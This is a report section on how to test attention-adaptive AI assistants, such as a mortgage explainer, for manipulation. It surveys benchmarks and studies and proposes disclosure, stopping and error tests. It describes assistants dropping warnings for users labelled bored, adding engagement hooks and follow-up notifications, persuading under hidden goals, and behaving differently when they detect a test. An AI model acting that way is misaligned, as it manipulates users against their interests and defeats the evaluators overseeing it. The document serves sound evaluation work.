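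A language model's answers vary between runs, so one complete explanation is weak evidence that it always includes the warning. If the assistant never drops the warning in n runs, testers can be 95% confident that it drops it in fewer than about 3/n of such conversations. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 borrowers in a million. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

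An explanation can also be slanted without leaving anything out. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of software that warns users about manipulation during a chat, includes test conversations scripted to favour one option. The chatbot describes that option warmly in two or three sentences and the alternative in one plain sentence. A mortgage assistant could describe the fixed loan just as briefly and flatly when the borrower looks bored. Testers should compare how much the assistant says about each loan and how favourably. They should also listen to the recordings, because a rushed warning looks the same in a transcript as a careful one.

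The same answer can keep people in a conversation longer if it arrives sooner. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a site where visitors compare chatbots, about 23% of which went on to a second question. Slower first answers led to fewer second questions, by about two percentage points for each unit on a logarithmic scale of slowness. The effect is small and the estimate is fairly uncertain, but an assistant could use it by answering faster whenever someone seemed about to leave, so testers should also record delays.

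### The disclosure test

In the disclosure test, researchers tell some participants at the start that the assistant may respond to their attention, and tell the others only at the end. If adaptation helps people understand the loan, it should help both groups. They should also record which loan each person chooses. If lowering the assistant's voice during the warning changes that choice only among people who don't know about the adaptation, the effect probably depends on people not noticing the adaptation.

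This test needs a lot of people because it compares two differences: the benefit of real over sham signals among people who know about the adaptation, and the same benefit among people who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that disclosure completely removes a benefit of 0.3, researchers would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total.

A simpler solution is to tell everyone in the main trial that the assistant adapts to them. Any improvement in comprehension will then have occurred with participants aware of the adaptation, so there is no need to measure how well a hidden version works. A developer would need a separate test of disclosure mainly to support claims based on earlier studies that hid the adaptation, as NeuroChat's did.

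If a tactic keeps working after users are told about it, the assistant may still be manipulating them, since people can know about a tactic and give in to it anyway. That is one reason to test at what point the assistant lets users end the conversation.

### The stopping test

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a definition of attention-capture designs as those that maximise people's time, visits or interactions against their will. By that definition, a long conversation isn't a problem if the user wanted one. Testers should therefore first ask participants what they want to find out and roughly how long they want to spend.

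Evaluators then note when the participant first shows understanding, for example by correctly explaining what happens to the payments when rates rise. They measure how much longer the assistant continues the conversation after that. Conversations should end sooner for people who have understood than for people who haven't. The assistant can take a little extra time to give a warning it hasn't given yet, but not to announce that there's a trick most buyers miss.

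Testers can also run this test with simulated users who give the same correct answer while the detector receives either bored or attentive signals. If the assistant keeps the apparently bored users longer, it may be using the signals to prolong the conversation. It could also be a fault if the assistant ends the conversation with bored users before giving the warning.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) publishes instructions for an AI judge to spot hooks. They cover cliffhangers, held-back information that the assistant could have given at once, and unfinished topics that give people a reason to return. They also cover "Feel free to reach out anytime", which seems harsh, because many people would consider it ordinary politeness. It would be reasonable to allow a mortgage assistant one such remark, but not a string of them.

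Replies after a goodbye are weak evidence that people wanted to continue. In the experiments on companion apps, many participants kept answering out of politeness even when they felt manipulated, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Some others replied briefly to object. A developer that counted all these replies as signs of satisfaction would badly overestimate how satisfied users were.

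An assistant could do well on a crude version of this test by ending every conversation after two minutes, so the results mean little without the delayed comprehension scores.

### The error test

The error test measures how much harm a detector's mistakes do. Researchers deliberately give the assistant the wrong label for some participants, such as "bored" when they are following closely or "attentive" when their minds have wandered. They compare these participants' comprehension and time with those of the fixed-pace arm. Everyone should get the full explanation before they leave. The sham arm will already contain many mistakes of this kind, so developers can start with its data.

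The harm from false alarms depends largely on how the assistant responds to them. Suppose one borrower sets off seven false alarms in a 20-minute explanation, and another, who fidgets, sets off 14. If the assistant pauses for five seconds after each alarm, it adds 35 seconds for the first borrower and 70 for the second, which is unfair but minor. If it drops a sentence each time, they miss seven and 14 sentences, and one of these could be the warning about rate rises.

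Averages across everyone can hide this difference. If a tenth of participants have ADHD, a trial with 175 people per arm will include only about 17 or 18 of them in each. With so few, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation or more. Researchers should recruit more people from the groups that detectors are most likely to misread, and report each group's false alarm rate and learning results.

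The test should also include people who have no difficulty with the explanation. An assistant that always finds a problem will seem helpful if everyone tested has one, but it will waste the time of people who don't. Danry and colleagues think their assistant may have over-interpreted harmless behaviour partly because it was instructed to look for likely difficulties.

An assistant can also respond too late. Danry and colleagues' system took 4.1 seconds on average to go from a gaze observation to a possible response. A voice assistant speaks about ten words in that time, so it could identify the listener's state correctly but respond to the wrong sentence. The borrower might look away while the assistant explains the opening rate, and the assistant might repeat the next sentence instead.

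### What existing benchmarks measure

Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own intentions. HumaneBench, described in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025), covers eight principles, including respect for users' attention. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted 26 sets of tests, including HumaneBench, to a common format.

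| Benchmark | Method | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | 660 prompts meant to provoke dark patterns, with one reply each from 14 models | Dark patterns in 48% of replies |
| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios and 15 models, tested as normal and with instructions to respect or ignore humane principles | Acceptable on most criteria normally, but over two-thirds of models became harmful when told to ignore the principles |
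| ImpactBench | 809 measures and ten models, in simulated conversations of up to six turns | Models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% |

DarkBench's results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest models it tested date from 2024. It found "user retention" in 77% of the relevant replies, but it defined this as fostering a sense of friendship, often by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. An assistant that padded a mortgage explanation without acting like a friend could have avoided that label.

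HumaneBench's most relevant finding is that instructions easily changed the models' behaviour. A lender writes its own instructions for the assistant, so a good score for the underlying model doesn't show how the lender's version will behave.

ImpactBench has the most recent results, though developers have released newer models since. Models avoided inviting users to continue or come back in only 1.7% of tests. They avoided the harms taken from HumaneBench in 34.0% of tests. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work for them, in 16.3% of tests.

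The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these figures don't show how often models do such things in ordinary use. The 1.7% might also include polite closing remarks. The majority view of outside experts matched the AI judge in 83.3% of comparable cases, but on four measures that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts agreed only 44.4% to 73.3% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model had built up a learner's understanding in steps, which is probably the measure closest to pacing.

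Longer conversations reveal things that single replies can't. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for help with a job offer. The model first set out the considerations, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it said, "Turn down this offer." It later said it had been too certain, so someone who read only the end of the conversation would have missed the problem. This user expressed frustration in words, but a mortgage assistant that inferred it from a face might become overconfident in the same way. The content test should include a "frustrated" signal to check for this.

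### Counting tactics and measuring decisions

Benchmarks like these rate what the model says. They don't measure its effect on people, which the ratings may not predict. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal of arguing for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and others did not. A third group of people read similarly one-sided information cards instead.

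In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or got them to act. So if a developer removed most of the manipulative phrases from an assistant, it might still be just as good at moving borrowers towards a particular loan.

The investment task is a useful model for testing a mortgage assistant. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar local sum, between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to the AI or read the cards, and then divided it again. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Both versions of the AI reversed more people's preferences and got more people to stake money than the cards did. A mortgage version could pay participants for choosing the loan that best fits a described household, and compare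 the choices they make when the assistant uses real attention signals with those they make when it uses sham ones.

The results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A lender can't assume that an assistant tested in one country will affect borrowers elsewhere in the same way.

None of these benchmarks or experiments gave the model live readings of the user's attention. An assistant could do well on all of them and still shorten a warning or add a hook to keep the user engaged once a detector labels them "bored". Written tests also don't measure the speed and tone of a spoken explanation.

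### Technical standards

Standards for systems that respond to emotion come closer to covering this kind of sensing, but they are less specific about results. IEEE 7014, published in 2024, sets out ethical practices for systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. An attention-adaptive assistant fits that description. The standard can help a developer decide what to consider and document, but it doesn't measure how much a borrower understands a week later.

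ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, is broader still. A company could be certified under it without running a trial of its assistant's pacing. A more useful standard here would specify the delayed test, the comparison arms and the results a developer must publish.

### Who should run the tests

The developer has to run the first round of tests because it controls the assistant and can fix any problems it finds. A lender that adds its own instructions should repeat the content and stopping tests on its version. Outsiders should then check the results and, ideally, write the comprehension questions, so that neither company can choose only easy ones.

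Outside researchers can test many models without special permission, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did. But they tested the models through interfaces for software developers, not finished products with their own instructions, memory and safeguards. Kran and colleagues had the same problem with companies' private instructions. To test an attention-adaptive assistant, outsiders also need to supply the attention signals. They could play a video of a bored person in front of the camera. This method is crude but doesn't need the company's cooperation, though faking the signals from a headset would be much harder.

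Auditors with the company's cooperation could do far more. They would need:

- the detector's output at each moment and the change it triggered
- the assistant's words and audio, with timings
- the version of the model and the lender's instructions
- everything the training rewarded, with its weight
- the measures the company used to choose between versions

With the first three, auditors could replay a conversation, change "bored" to "attentive" at one point, and see whether the warning still appears. The last two matter because tests can cover only some situations. If the company rewarded return visits, or chose the version that produced more of them, auditors would know where to look for problems.

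Complete logs also let researchers study what keeps people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat histories of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Auditors could make the same calculation for hooks. It wouldn't prove that hooks caused the extra messages, since people who are already absorbed may receive more hooks, but it could identify what to test in an experiment.

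Such logs contain the information that users may have asked the company to delete. Auditors should therefore use test accounts and paid volunteers who have agreed to be recorded, rather than ask the company to keep records of when every borrower was bored.

Funding is a harder problem, because an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or a fund shared by several companies could choose the auditor instead. Companies can also make their own tests easier to check by publishing the methods, as Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did when they tested their company's model.

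### After release

People use a finished product differently from how participants use it in a trial. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for well-being, recommends inviting users to answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. It also recommends testing whether repeated conversations increase regret or reliance on the assistant, and rerunning the tests after updates. A mortgage lender, for example, could ask willing borrowers a month later whether and when their payment can rise.

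The users who reply to a follow-up may be the ones who understood best, so a good score alone wouldn't prove much. A developer could get a fairer comparison by randomly giving some consenting users the fixed-pace version and following up with both groups in the same way. If the adaptive group spends more time with the assistant but understands no more, the developer should switch the adaptation off.

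### How a developer could pass and still capture attention

A developer could pass the content test by giving everybody the same hooks, so that bored and attentive borrowers hear identical, needlessly long explanations. The stopping test should detect this, but only if testers compare the assistant with a plain explanation as well as with itself.

It could also win the four-arm trial by making the other arms worse. A fixed-pace explanation delivered in a monotone with no pauses would be easy to beat. Researchers should publish recordings from every arm and let an independent teacher improve the fixed-pace version before the trial begins.

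The assistant might behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule this out for the models they examined. Invented attention readings that switch neatly from 0.2 to 0.9 could reveal the test, so testers should use readings recorded from real people and mix test conversations with ordinary ones.

Tests of single conversations also miss attempts to bring the user back. The assistant could explain adjustable rates clearly, end the conversation promptly, and send a notification the next morning: "Ready for the one thing most borrowers miss?" Each conversation would look short and useful. To find the problem, testers would have to count the notifications and add up the borrower's time over several weeks.
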